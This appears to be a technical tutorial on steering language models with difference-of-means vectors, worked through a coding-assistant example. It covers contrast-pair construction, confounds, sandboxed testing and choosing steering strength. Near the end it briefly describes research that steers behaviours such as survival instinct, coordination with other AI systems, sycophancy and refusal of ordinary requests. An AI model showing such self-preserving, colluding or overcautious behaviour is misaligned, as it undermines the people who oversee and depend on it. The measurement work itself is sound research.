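Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They steered at two layers of each model, with 500 concepts for each layer. A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for showing the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks a, b and c:

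score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

The score is 0 if any mark is 0, so a fluent answer that fully shows the concept but ignores the user's question scores 0. An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5.

Prompting averaged 0.894 and difference-of-means steering 0.239, although the researchers chose the best steering strength for each concept. Prompting averaged 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while difference-of-means steering averaged 0.24 on both. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect steering to catch up as models grow.

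AxBench may be an unusually hard test of steering. Its concepts come from automatically written labels for features inside the models, and many are narrow. Fan and colleagues decided not to use its concept list because it contained entries such as "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems", which suit few prompts. A broad tendency, such as opening with code, may be easier to steer.

More elaborate methods have since narrowed the gap. Heyman and Vandeputte trained interventions at every layer, with strengths that varied by token, to imitate the effect of a prompt. On part of AxBench, their best method scored 0.871 on the smaller model and 1.120 on the larger one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. On the smaller model, the gain came with less relevant answers. The method also beat prompting on personality traits in all three models tested, but not consistently on format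 instructions.

This method learns by imitating a prompt, so the team would first need a prompt that works. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) still describes prompting as a strong baseline that can balance control and quality better than steering does.

A vector may still be worth adding to an instruction. In Heyman and Vandeputte's format tests, Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, succeeded on 72.5% of answers with a written instruction alone. Adding their single-layer method, which varies the steering strength, raised this to 89.8%, while coherence fell slightly, from 84.6 to 82.2. Accuracy also rose on the other three models. Steering might also help when a model gradually stops following its instructions during a long answer, or when text in the user's message leads it to ignore them.

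A rough trial can show whether any of this applies to the coding example. Bas and Novak report that about ten examples are enough to capture a steering direction, while 100 or more allow stronger steering before the answers degrade. The team can therefore write ten pairs, compute a vector and run 20 in-scope prompts in four ways: with no intervention, with the instruction, with the vector at several strengths, and with both.

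Suppose 7 of the 20 answers open with working code when the team does not intervene, 17 when it adds the instruction, 13 when it adds the vector and 19 when it adds both. The vector has some effect, so the behaviour is worth pursuing. But the gap between 17 and 19 could easily be chance, and the team would need a larger test to know whether the vector adds anything to the instruction. If no strength had produced more than 7 or 8 such answers, the team should have tried a different layer or better pairs, and settled for the instruction if those failed.

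### Steering only the prompts in scope

Conditional steering adds the vector only when a prompt meets a condition. In the coding example, the condition is that the prompt is in scope.

One way to detect this uses the same arithmetic as steering. The team collects prompts that are in scope and prompts that are not, records an activation at the end of each, and subtracts the average of the out-of-scope group from the average of the in-scope group. This gives a direction u. For a new prompt with activation h, the software computes a score:

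s = h · u

If s is above a threshold t, the software adds αv while the model writes its answer. Otherwise it leaves the activations unchanged. With a threshold of 5, for example, "How do I reverse a list in Python?" might score 8 and switch the vector on, while "Why does this deadlock?" might score 3 and leave it off.

AxBench offers some evidence that such a switch could work. Difference-of-means directions steered poorly there, but they were among the best methods for detecting concepts. They scored a text that contained a concept above one that didn't about 94% of the time.

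Detecting scope may be harder. "Why does this deadlock?" and "How do I fix this deadlock?" share most of their words and their topic, but only the second is in scope. Even a low rate of false positives also causes many mistakes when most prompts are out of scope. If 100 of 1,000 prompts are in scope, and the switch turns on for 90 of them and for 5% of the other 900, it steers 135 answers, of which 45, or a third, should have been left alone. Raising the threshold would reduce that number but leave more in-scope prompts unsteered.

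The software can also turn steering on or off at each token. In Heyman and Vandeputte's method, it multiplies the vector by max(0, h · w + b), where the direction w and the number b come from training, so a token gets no steering when h · w + b is negative. The researchers designed this to imitate prompts rather than to keep steering within a scope, so the team would have to include out-of-scope prompts in the training and check that the vector stayed off for them.

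A simpler option is to use a separate model to classify each prompt as in or out of scope. This adds a step for every prompt, but the classifier can apply the scope and rulings exactly as the team wrote them. The team could also use the classifier to decide when to add the written instruction, so conditional control isn't by itself a reason to prefer a vector.

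## Building the contrast pairs

The coding team now has a specification that two readers apply in the same way, and a rough trial with ten pairs suggests that a vector can make the model begin with working code more often. The next step is to build the full set of pairs, and most of that work is keeping confounds out of them.

### Drawing the prompts

The team collects 400 questions from its users that seem to be in scope and checks each one against the specification. (Counts for the coding example are again illustrative.) A dataset's own labels can't replace this check. In *AMBISTEER*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) steered vision-language models, which take an image along with text. They wanted the models to notice ambiguous questions, such as "What is the man holding?" when the picture shows several men. One of their two datasets was meant to contain ambiguous questions, but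 when an annotator compared 1,928 of these with their images, only 995 were ambiguous. Another 633 clearly were not, and the rest were uncertain or unusable.

Before writing any pairs, the team sets aside 100 of its questions as the held-out set and another 60 for choosing the layer and steering strength, which leaves 240 for the pairs. The team also adds 50 out-of-scope prompts to the held-out set, including "why" questions and requests for an answer without code.

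The team divides the questions by task so that the final test doesn't include tasks used to build the vector. "How do I reverse a list?" and "How do I print a list backwards?" go into the same group despite their different wording. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026), a study of logical errors, took a similar precaution by using different names and relations in each part of its data.

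### Three ways to build a pair

With opposed instructions, the team gives the model the same question twice, each time after a different instruction, and the model writes both answers. The instructions might be "Start with working code, then explain it briefly" and "Start with a brief explanation, then give the code."

With opposed answers, there is no instruction. The team supplies two different answers to the same question.

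In a forced choice, the prompt contains the question and both answers, labelled A and B. The two texts in a pair are identical except for the final letter, which is A in one and B in the other. Panickssery and colleagues built their sycophancy pairs this way.

| Construction | What differs between the two texts | What else can get into the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed instructions | The instruction and the resulting answer | The wording of the instruction and any side effects of following it |
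| Opposed answers | The whole answer | Length, format, tone, vocabulary and correctness |
| Forced choice | One letter | The letter itself, and the difference between choosing an answer and writing one |

The letter is the easiest of these to deal with. Let b be the difference due to the behaviour and a the difference between the letters A and B. If the positive answer is option A in a share p of the pairs, the average difference is

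v = b + (2p − 1)a

If the positive answer is A in every contrast pair, the steering vector contains all of a, the difference between the model's activations for the letters A and B. If the positive answer is A in 60% of pairs (p = 0.6), the vector contains a fifth of a, and if it is A in half of them (p = 0.5), the letter difference cancels out.

After Riedler and colleagues balanced the letters, the vector's direction in the layers they steered separated the two kinds of answer at least 99.2% of the time but identified the letter no better than chance. The letter was still easy to detect in early layers, so balancing the pairs doesn't make every layer equally safe to use.

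They also compared forced choice with opposed answers, using the same questions and answers. They gave the models a written instruction as well, and a classifier decided whether to add or subtract the vector for each question. The models handled 77% of questions appropriately with the forced-choice vectors and 72% with the opposed-answer vectors. This comparison somewhat favours forced choice, because the researchers had used the forced-choice vectors to decide which layers to steer. The better construction depended on the model. On one of the two tasks, the model Molmo2 scored 88% with opposed answers and 75% with forced choice.

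The coding team decides to write opposed answers first. A forced choice needs them as its options, and a prompt with opposed instructions can include them as examples, so the team can use the same answers in all three constructions.

### The code-block confound

Here is a pair that someone might easily write on the first day:

> Question: How do I add up the numbers in a list in Python?
>
> Positive text:
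>
> ```python
> print(sum([4, 7, 9]))
> ```
>
> Negative text:
>
> Great question! Adding up numbers is a very common task in programming. The usual way is to start with a total of zero, go through the list one item at a time and add each number to the total. When you reach the end, the total is your answer.

Both answers are correct. The positive text meets the specification, and the negative text shows the counterpart behaviour. But if the other pairs look like this one, every positive text has a code block and no negative text does. The vector may then encode little more than opening a code block, and steering with it could produce code blocks containing code that crashes.

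Suppose a code block shifts the activation by the same amount c wherever it occurs. If a share p of the positive texts and a share q of the negative texts contain one, the average difference includes

(p − q) × c

In the bad set p is 1 and q is 0, so the vector contains all of c. The team can't remove the code from the positive texts, but it can add code to the negative ones. Then p and q are both 1 and the shift cancels. In a real model the shift will vary between texts, so part of it will probably remain.

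The code in the negative texts should usually be a fragment that doesn't run as written, so that the pairs still differ in whether the user gets working code. The fragment should be incomplete rather than wrong, so that the pairs don't also differ in correctness. The positive texts also need a little prose, so that the presence of prose doesn't distinguish them from the negative texts.

The bad pair has other differences too. The positive text is 3 words long and the negative text 49, counting anything between two spaces as a word. Only the negative text greets the user, and it describes a loop while the positive text uses a built-in function. The team's repair deals with all of these:

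> Question: How do I add up the numbers in a list in Python?
>
> Positive text:
>
> ```python
> numbers = [4, 7, 9]
> print(sum(numbers))
> ```
>
> This prints 20. The built-in sum function adds up every number in the list.
>
> Negative text:
>
> You can pass the list to Python's built-in sum function. It adds up every number in the list.
>
> ```python
> sum(numbers)
> ```

The two texts are now 20 and 19 words long. They use the same language and method, and both are friendly enough. The code in the negative text fails because it never defines `numbers`.

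The team had hoped that the vector might also shorten answers, but making both sides of each pair equally short gives up most of that chance. They matched the lengths because long negative texts would make brevity a confound.

### Three finished pairs

> Question: How do I reverse a list in Python?
>
> Positive text:
>
> ```python
> items = [3, 1, 2]
> print(items[::-1])
> ```
>
> This prints [2, 1, 3]. The slice makes a reversed copy, so the original list keeps its order.
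>
> Negative text:
>
> Take a slice of the list with a step of -1. The slice makes a reversed copy, so the original list keeps its order.
>
> ```python
> items[::-1]
> ```

The next pair uses a shell command, which the specification counts as code:

> Question: How do I count the lines in every .txt file in a folder?
>
> Positive text:
>
> ```bash
> wc -l *.txt
> ```
>
> Run this in the folder that holds the files. It prints one count per file and then a total.
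>
> Negative text:
>
> The wc command counts lines with the -l option. It prints one count per file and then a total.
>
> ```bash
> wc -l FILENAMES
> ```

The last pair is in JavaScript:

> Question: How do I remove duplicates from an array in JavaScript?
>
> Positive text:
>
> ```javascript
> const items = [3, 1, 3, 2];
> console.log([...new Set(items)]);
> ```
>
> A Set keeps one copy of each value, in the original order, and the spread syntax turns it back into an array.
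>
> Negative text:
>
> A Set keeps one copy of each value, in the original order, and the spread syntax turns it back into an array.
>
> ```javascript
> const items = [3, 1, 3, 2];
> console.log([...new Set(items)]);
> ```

In the JavaScript pair, both texts contain the same code and the same sentence, in the opposite order. The negative text fails the specification only because 22 words come before the code, when the limit is 10. The two texts can't differ in length, tone or correctness. But a set of only such pairs wouldn't contrast working code with fragments, so the team uses this format for about a third of the pairs.

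### Confounds in published vectors

Yuan and Vlachos describe a vector that seemed to repair a model's reasoning but had only changed which label the model favoured. They tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on whether one statement follows from another. The model correctly accepted that if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice. But it also accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice, and it never answered "contradiction".

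In one experiment, researchers built a vector from the difference between cases where the model succeeded and cases where it failed. When they added it only to questions whose correct answer was "contradiction", the model got all of them right. They then added it to questions whose correct answer was "entailment", which the model had been answering with 99.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 40.4% because the model now labelled valid inferences as contradictions.

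The cause was what the researchers call a label-outcome confound. Success and failure coincided almost perfectly with the label the model gave, so the pairs couldn't separate better reasoning from a preference for one word. Extracting the vector by another method instead of the difference of means barely helped, and accuracy still fell to 44.2%. The evidence of damage comes mainly from this one small model. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters improved on the same kind of question, but it had started at only 45.2%, so it had little competence to lose.

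In the coding example, "code block" could have the same role as "contradiction". If the team tests the vector only on questions where the answer should open with a code block, the team can't tell whether it has found a vector for working code or one for code blocks.

Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent confounds in *AutoLexSteer* by putting shared content in both sides of a contrast pair. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", they asked it to guess a word from a list of clues. The positive clues were money, finance, teller and account, and the negative clues were money, finance, bonds and reserve. The shared clues keep both lists on the same topic and should largely cancel, leaving the clues that fit only one of the words. The JavaScript pair above takes the same idea further.

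The researchers used similar lists to build vectors for refusal and honesty in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and compared them with forced-choice vectors. A judge scored the refusals from 0 to 2:

| Method | Harmful requests (higher is better) | Ordinary requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Forced choice | 1.36 | 0.58 |
| Clue lists | 1.66 | 0.28 |

With the clue lists, the model refused more often where the researchers wanted it to and less often where they didn't. The results for honesty followed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues call these results preliminary. They chose the contrasting behaviours by hand, and GPT-4o both generated the clues and judged the answers.

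Their work on single words also shows how much a vector depends on the negative side of the pair. They built five vectors for "bank", each against a different related word, such as "treasury" or "lender". The vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to 0.4 with each other, although all five had the same target. The vector built against "treasury" worked well where the model would otherwise have written "treasury", but where it would have written "lender", the steered text drifted to some other related word. Averaging the five vectors improved the results, and the average also worked to some extent against related words not used to build it.

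The coding team should vary its explanations. Some can list steps, others can describe the function to use, and others can start with the idea behind the method. If all of them began with "You can", the vector might only steer the model away from that opening.

### Where to read the activations

The team also has to choose the tokens at which it records activations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* compares six combinations of text and reading position, on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It covers 20 targets, such as mentioning cats, sounding angry, using many emojis and refusing to answer. An answer counted as a success only if it showed the target and was still readable. Average success rates were:

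| Text used to build the vector | Read at the last token | Averaged over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer alone | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The researchers kept the best result from a range of layers and strengths, so a team that fixes its settings in advance should expect weaker results. The figures are also averages over several ways of turning activations into a vector, and the difference of means is only one of them.

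The last row is surprising because those texts contain the behaviour itself. According to the researchers, the useful state comes just before the behaviour. At the end of a prompt that contains an instruction to use emojis and then a question, the model has to compute how an answer with emojis will begin. Once the emojis have appeared, the activations largely reflect what is already in the text, and adding those activations back doesn't necessarily make the model produce more emojis.

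This account also explains why averaging over the instruction, question and answer came close to the best result. An answer full of emojis contains many points where the model is about to write another one, and the average includes them. On the Qwen model, averaging did slightly better than reading the last token of the instruction and question, at 52.7% against 50.6%.

To separate the two kinds of state, the researchers used 16 short-answer tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word. The model has to compute "small" from "big" before it writes "small", and writing it completes the task. Vectors taken from just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over a text that already contained it.

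They also removed from the answer-based vectors whatever pointed in the same direction as the state before the behaviour. If v is the vector and u is that direction, the remainder is

v − (v · u / ‖u‖²) u

For example, if v is (3, 1) and u is (1, 0), the remainder is (0, 1). For vectors averaged over the instruction, question and answer, this removal reduced the success rate from 52.1% to 30.5% on Gemma, from 52.7% to 33.4% on Qwen and from 23.1% to 14.9% on Llama. Removing a large part of any vector might weaken it, so the experiments with short answers are better evidence for the account. The researchers note that an earlier study of a few persona traits reached a different conclusion about which texts to use.

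If they are right, the best activation for the coding team to record is probably the one just before the answer starts, because the model chooses between code and an explanation at the start of its answer. But the two texts in each printed pair are identical up to that point. The model computes each activation from the tokens so far, so both activations are the same and their difference is zero.

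To get a difference there, the team has to change something earlier in the text. In the study, the most successful texts began with an instruction and three complete examples, then gave a new question and an answer that stopped just before the target. The team can build similar texts from the answers it has already written. The positive text starts with the instruction to put code first and three positive answers, and the negative text starts with the opposite instruction and three negative answers. Both end with the same new question, and the team records the activation at the last token before the model's reply.

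Even this activation contains a lot that has nothing to do with the behaviour, such as the topic of the question. The researchers therefore ran the final question and the start of its answer again without the instruction and examples, and subtracted the result:

difference = activation with instruction and examples − activation without them

They call this tail subtraction, because the control keeps only the tail of the text. With vectors made by averaging, the success rates were:

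| Model | Nothing subtracted | Ordinary negative texts subtracted | Matched control subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 28.8% | 60.1% | 86.3% |
| Llama | 16.8% | 34.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen | 40.6% | 58.4% | 72.5% |

The coding team may gain less from the matched control, because its positive and negative texts already end with the same question. The control also doesn't specify the counterpart behaviour, so if the model already opens with code on a third of the questions, those questions provide little contrast. The team can build one vector with each kind of subtraction and compare them on the 60 tuning questions.

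### How the wording gets into the vector

When the team uses instructions, the wording of the specification can affect the vector directly. If someone pastes "at most 60 words of prose" from the specification into the positive instruction and puts no limit in the negative one, the vector will probably push the model towards shorter answers, even if the team has matched the lengths of all the example answers.

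To produce sycophantic answers, one instruction in *Persona Matters* tells the model to agree with users "even if you have to compromise factual accuracy". The opposite trait is candour. A vector built from these instructions may combine agreement with inaccuracy, and someone who wanted only agreement would have no way to turn off the inaccuracy.

The team can reduce the problem by giving both instructions the same structure. For example, "Start with working code, then explain it briefly" and "Start with a brief explanation, then give the code" both ask for code and a short explanation. Neither contains "don't" or mentions a number. The one deliberate difference in content is that only the positive instruction includes the word "working".

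Paraphrasing the instructions also helps. *Persona Matters* and *PERSONA* both use five versions of each instruction, so that the quirks of any one wording have less effect. The team can compute a separate vector from each version and compare them. If four vectors have high cosine similarities with one another and the fifth doesn't, the fifth wording probably has an effect of its own.

Some confounds come from the model, so rewording the contrast pairs won't remove them. In *PERSONA*, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" pointed partly in the same direction. *PERSONA* suggests that the training data often describes anxious people as inattentive. A coding model may similarly associate answers that open with code with a particular tone or programming language.

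### Filtering the pairs

The team runs all the code and has the judge from the earlier agreement test label both texts in each of the 240 pairs. The team keeps a pair only if the judge labels the positive text "yes" and the negative text "no", the negative explanation is correct, and the lengths differ by at most a fifth. Suppose 150 pairs remain.

Published filters differ in what they require. *Persona Matters* sets a minimum score for each answer, while Lu and colleagues, who built vectors for 240 character traits, required a gap between the two sides. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and they kept a trait only if at least ten pairs of prompts produced scores 50 or more points apart. Scores of 90 and 60 would satisfy a minimum of 50 but would not count under this rule, because they are only 30 points apart.

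A team can also use Lu and colleagues' rule to decide when to stop. If a model can't produce ten clearly different pairs for a behaviour, the instructions aren't changing what it does, and the average difference between the pairs would mostly reflect things other than that behaviour.

Wang and colleagues filtered much more heavily, keeping about 130 of every 500 pairs of clue lists. They removed lists that gave away the answer, lists of clearly unequal length and near-duplicates, and had GPT-4o check the rest. They also dropped pairs if a simple classifier couldn't tell the positive activations from the negative ones, although good separation doesn't guarantee good steering. When they moved from words to behaviours, they had to turn off a check for near-synonyms because it was deleting useful clues, such as "truthful" for honesty. The coding team should read a sample of what its filters throw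 away, especially if one filter removes far more than the others.

Filtering can introduce a confound if the team drops single answers instead of whole pairs. Suppose 30 of 150 questions are about databases and the judge rejects the negative answer to every one. If the team removes only those answers, 20% of the positive texts are about databases and none of the negative ones are. By the formula for code blocks, the vector then contains a fifth of the difference between database questions and the rest.

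People should also read some of the surviving pairs. Riedler and colleagues had a language model write their negative answers, each meant to settle on one reading of an ambiguous question. They read 100 of them and found one that did not. They also warn that using a single model may have given the negative answers a recognisable style, which the vector could have picked up. The coding team can reduce this risk by having the same person or model write both sides of each pair.

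### How many pairs are enough

The number of pairs in published work varies widely. Riedler and colleagues had 728 training examples for one dataset and 900 for the other. *PERSONA* combines five pairs of instructions with 20 questions. Earlier experiments by Braun and by Bas and Novak suggested that about ten pairs can be enough to find a direction.

A short calculation shows why both can be reasonable. Let m be the average difference that the team would get from an unlimited number of pairs of the same kind. Suppose the difference in a single pair is typically r times as long as m, because of details specific to that question. If these details are independent from pair to pair, the average of N pairs has a cosine similarity with m of about

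1 / √(1 + (r² − 1)/N)

In Braun's experiments, r was about 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and more than 4 for the hardest. The formula gives:

| | 10 pairs | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| r = 4 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Ten pairs are therefore enough for a rough trial if the pairs agree well on the behaviour. For a harder behaviour, using 100 pairs helps a lot, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds little. The coding team's 150 pairs would give about 0.99 in the easy case and 0.95 in the hard one.

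Adding more pairs doesn't remove a confound that they all share, so after the first hundred or so, the team's time is probably better spent checking the pairs than writing more.

### Checks before steering

A word count can reveal some confounds. The team lists the words and phrases that occur much more often in one set of texts than in the other. The phrase "This prints" appears in 90 of the 150 positive texts, as it does in two of the printed examples, but in none of the negative texts. With p at 0.6 and q at 0, the vector could include a tendency to announce the output. The team removes the phrase from most of the positive texts and adds the expected result to some of the negative ones.

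Riedler and colleagues found a similar cue in the wording of their prompts. On one of their datasets, a classifier given only the words of each question, not the image, identified the ambiguous ones 83.7% of the time. On the other dataset, it did so only 59.2% of the time.

Shuffling the labels tests whether the pairs have any direction in common. The team tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its positive and negative texts, then recomputes the average difference. Any shared difference cancels, leaving a vector about r/√N times as long as the original. With r = 3 and N = 150 pairs, this ratio is 0.24, so the original vector should be about four times as long as the shuffled one. If the two are about equally long, the pairs have no detectable direction in common. A large gap doesn't rule out a confound, though, since a code block in every positive text would also produce a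 long vector. The team keeps a few shuffled vectors as controls for the final test.

The team then checks for pairs that don't match the rest. For each pair, it computes the cosine similarity between that pair's difference and the average difference of the other 149, and reads the 20 pairs with the lowest values. Some may have swapped labels. Others may involve an unusual task, such as writing a regular expression (a compact pattern for matching text), where the positive answer is so short that the prose outweighs the code. The team corrects the mistakes but keeps the unusual tasks if they are in scope. Deleting every mismatched pair would raise the measured agreement without making the vector work on those tasks.

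The 20 pairs that agree most closely with the average are also worth reading. If nearly all of them share a feature that the specification doesn't mention, the vector may mainly represent that feature.

Finally, the team writes 20 new pairs that reverse the suspected confound. If that confound is the use of code blocks, the positive text gives working code as plain text, and the negative text opens with a code block containing a fragment that fails. For the question about counting lines, the positive text would start with `wc -l *.txt` outside a code block, and the negative text would start with `wc -l FILENAMES` inside one.

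Suppose the first coordinate stands for opening with working code and the second for opening a code block. The difference in a reversed pair is (1, −1). The vector (0.9, 0.2) has a dot product of 0.7 with this difference, so it still ranks the positive text higher. The vector (0.3, 0.9) has a dot product of −0.6, so it ranks the broken fragment in a code block higher. If the team's vector ranks the positive text higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, it probably doesn't mainly represent code blocks. If it does so in only 5, the team has to revisit the pairs.

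This test only shows how the vector sorts existing texts, so the team adds a small steering trial modelled on the audit by Yuan and Vlachos. The team looks for questions that the model already answers correctly at least 95% of the time, and on which the suspected confound would lead to a wrong answer. It then steers the model with the vector on all these questions and counts the new errors. The coding team can use 20 questions from users who need a command as plain text because they will paste it into a form that doesn't display formatting. Suppose the unsteered model gets 19 right. If the steered model still gives 18 or 19 working commands in plain text, the vector has passed. If the steered model puts 15 in code blocks, the team has to repair the pairs and recompute the vector.

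## Measuring whether the steering worked

The coding team has a vector built from 150 contrast pairs and needs to know how well it works. The team turns each clause of the specification into a check, uses the checks to choose a steering strength, and then tests that choice once on new questions. (Counts for the coding example are still illustrative.)

### A check for each clause

| Clause | Check | Who or what does it |
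|---|---|---|
| Code comes first | At most 10 words, including comments, before the first working line of code | A program |
| At most 60 words of prose | Remove the code and count the remaining words, leaving out warnings about a specific harm | A program, after a judge has marked the warnings |
| The code parses and runs | Run it in an isolated environment and see whether it finishes without an error | A program |
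| The code does what the user asked | Compare the result with a test for that task | A program, with a test that a person wrote |
| Everything else stays the same | Compare steered and unsteered answers for language, tone, warnings and refusals, and look for unwanted code in answers to out-of-scope prompts | A judge |

An answer has the right form if the code comes first and the prose stays within the limit. It is a full success if the code also runs and does what the user asked.

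For the question about adding up the numbers in a list, the positive answer in the finished pair has no words before the code and 14 after it, so it has the right form. The software runs the code and gets 20, which is correct for the list in the answer. It then replaces that list with [10, −3], runs the code again and checks that the result is 7.

The isolated environment, or sandbox, is a temporary copy of an operating system with no access to the network or the team's files. Without a sandbox, a faulty answer about deleting old files could delete the team's files. The software also stops any program that runs longer than ten seconds, because a steered model may write a loop that never ends. Before running an answer, the software installs any library the answer names and fills in the marked placeholders, as the specification allows.

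Some testing tools isolate code less than this. *CodeEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that write code, runs each answer in its own namespace, which keeps the variables from one test out of the next but doesn't stop a program from deleting files. *CodeEval* also gives partial credit for the share of tests passed, while the coding specification requires an answer to pass every test.

The program that separates code from prose needs testing too. *HPC-Bench* (2026) sorts the errors that models make when writing programs for powerful computers. In one of its three sets of results, 79 of the 232 compilation failures happened because the output contained formatting marks or ordinary text where code should have been. If the coding team's software copied such marks into the program, it would report good code as broken, so the team reads twenty of the failures before trusting the count.

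### Why running the code is not enough

The program `print("done")` runs without an error, whatever the user asked for. If the team checked only whether code runs, a vector that made the model open every answer with this line would get a perfect score.

Models also write plausible programs that run but give the wrong result. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), agents wrote programs to retrieve figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. Of the programs that produced an answer, 46 of 71 (65%) gave a wrong one under the least favourable condition, and 18 of 87 (21%) did under the most favourable. *CodeTD* (2026) estimates that about 78% of the incorrect code from modern models contains logic errors, while syntax errors are rare.

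A judging model that only reads the code can miss these errors. *MintEval* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 judge programs that were supposed to carry out a trading strategy described in words, without running them. It accepted all 55 of the programs by Claude Opus 5.5 that ran but did not trade as instructed, and all 120 such programs by GPT-5.4-mini. It did reject all seven programs that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong instruction. The coding team needs to catch faulty programs written for the right task, which this judge missed, so it has to run the code.

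A test can also be too weak. Suppose an answer about reversing a list contains this code:

```python
items = [1, 2, 3]
print(sorted(items, reverse=True))
```

The code prints [3, 2, 1], which is the correct result for [1, 2, 3], even though it sorts the list in descending order instead of reversing it. If the test replaces the list with [3, 1, 2], the code still prints [3, 2, 1], but the correct result is [2, 1, 3]. Changing the input also catches an answer that prints a fixed result. For the question about counting lines, the test puts text files of known lengths in a folder, along with a file of another type that the command should ignore.

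Benchmarks have had the same problem. HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 Python problems, averages only 7.7 tests per problem. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that pass rates fell by 15% when other researchers used 80 times as many tests. The coding team can't write hundreds of tests for every question, but it can choose a few inputs that are likely to expose mistakes, such as an empty list or one with repeated values. A person should choose these inputs because models have difficulty writing tests for complicated edge cases, according to the same paper.

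The team tries each test on one correct program and two wrong ones before using it. The team also reads some of the answers that pass. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers read 212 changes that models had written for open-source projects and found that a high pass rate on the projects' own tests did not guarantee correct code. Some of the incorrect changes did nothing.

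Some questions are too expensive or unsafe to test directly. If an answer would send real payments, for instance, the team can run it against a simulated payment service. If that isn't possible, the team should report the question as untested and leave it out of both the steered and unsteered totals.

### Choosing the steering strength

The team originally set aside 60 questions for tuning. With a success rate near 50%, a sample of 60 leaves an uncertainty of about plus or minus 13 percentage points, which is too much to compare steering strengths. The team collects another 140 in-scope questions, writes tests for them, and collects 100 out-of-scope questions. Code in an answer to an out-of-scope question counts as unwanted if the user asked for no code, or if the answer opens with code when the user wanted an explanation. The team decides in advance to accept unwanted code in at most 10%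 of these answers.

| α | Right form, of 200 | Full success, of 200 | Share of right-form answers that pass the test | Unwanted code, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 42 | 88% | 4 |
| 1 | 104 | 90 | 87% | 6 |
| 2 | 156 | 124 | 79% | 17 |
| 3 | 182 | 88 | 48% | 45 |

The best choice is α = 1, given the 10% limit on out-of-scope answers that contain unwanted code. At α = 2, the model gives the most full successes, 124, but 17% of the out-of-scope answers contain unwanted code. A team that counted only the form of the answers would choose α = 3, where 91% have the right form. But more than half of those answers contain code that fails, and the model gives fewer full successes than at α = 1.

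The limit results in 34 fewer full successes in 200, and whether this is worthwhile depends on the share of users' prompts that are in scope. Going from α = 1 to α = 2 adds 17 successes per 100 in-scope prompts and 11 unwanted code answers per 100 out-of-scope prompts. If only 100 of every 1,000 prompts are in scope, the higher strength adds 17 successes and 99 unwanted answers. If 900 are in scope, it adds 153 successes and 11 unwanted answers. A team whose prompts are mostly in scope might reasonably set a looser limit, while a team whose prompts are mostly out of scope should consider a switch that adds the vector only to in-scope prompts.

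The written instruction, "Give working code first, then at most 60 words of prose", is tested with the same checks, because prompting often works better than steering.

### How certain the result is

Another 200 questions would probably not give exactly 90 successes at α = 1. If p is the observed success rate and n the number of questions, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

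With 90 successes in 200 trials, p is 0.45 and the interval is 38% to 52%. The unsteered model succeeded 21% of the time, with an interval of 15% to 27%, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The figure for unwanted code is less certain. The formula above works poorly for small counts. Wilson's interval works better and gives about 3% to 12% for 6 of 100, so the true rate could be above the 10% limit. To rule this out, the team needs more out-of-scope questions in the final test. These questions are easy to add because they need no code tests, so the team increases the number in the held-out set from 50 to 300.

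The team then fixes and records the model version, the vector, the layer, the strength, the tokens at which the software adds the vector, the text-generation settings, the specification, the tests and the judge. It runs the held-out questions only after that.

Suppose the steered model succeeds on 43 of the 100 held-out in-scope questions and the unsteered model on 20. Steering turned 28 failures into successes and 5 successes into failures, for a gain of 23 points with a 95% interval of about 13 to 33. The team reads the five new failures because they may have something in common, such as a library that needs explaining. Of the 300 out-of-scope answers, 17 contain unwanted code. That is 6%, with an interval of about 4% to 9%, so the choice meets the limit.

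If 40 of those answers had contained unwanted code, the choice would have failed. The team could then have gone back to tuning, but it would have needed a new held-out set, because if it tried α = 0.5 on the same questions, their score would no longer be an independent test.

### The same procedure on seven behaviours

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used this sequence of selecting, freezing and confirming on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Raj tested the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues had studied: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination (making things up), corrigibility, survival instinct, a preference for immediate rewards, and coordination with other AI systems. All the vectors were differences of means.

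For each behaviour, Raj divided the questions into one set for building the vector, one for tuning and one for the final test. Each question had two possible answers, and the score was the probability the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. Raj first chose the layer where adding and subtracting the vector had the largest combined effect. In three of the models that layer was near the middle, and in Qwen2.5 it was about two thirds of the way through.

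With the layer fixed, Raj chose the strength between −2 and 2 that had the largest effect without damaging the model's general abilities too much. Raj measured those abilities with three multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers academic subjects, ARC-Challenge covers science, and HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. Raj tried limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points on the loss of accuracy.

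Raj computed a 95% interval for the change in accuracy on each test and accepted a strength only if the lower end of every interval stayed within the limit. For example, if accuracy fell by half a point, with an interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1, that strength would meet the 3-point limit but not the 1-point limit. If no other strength was acceptable, Raj chose α = 0, which means no steering.

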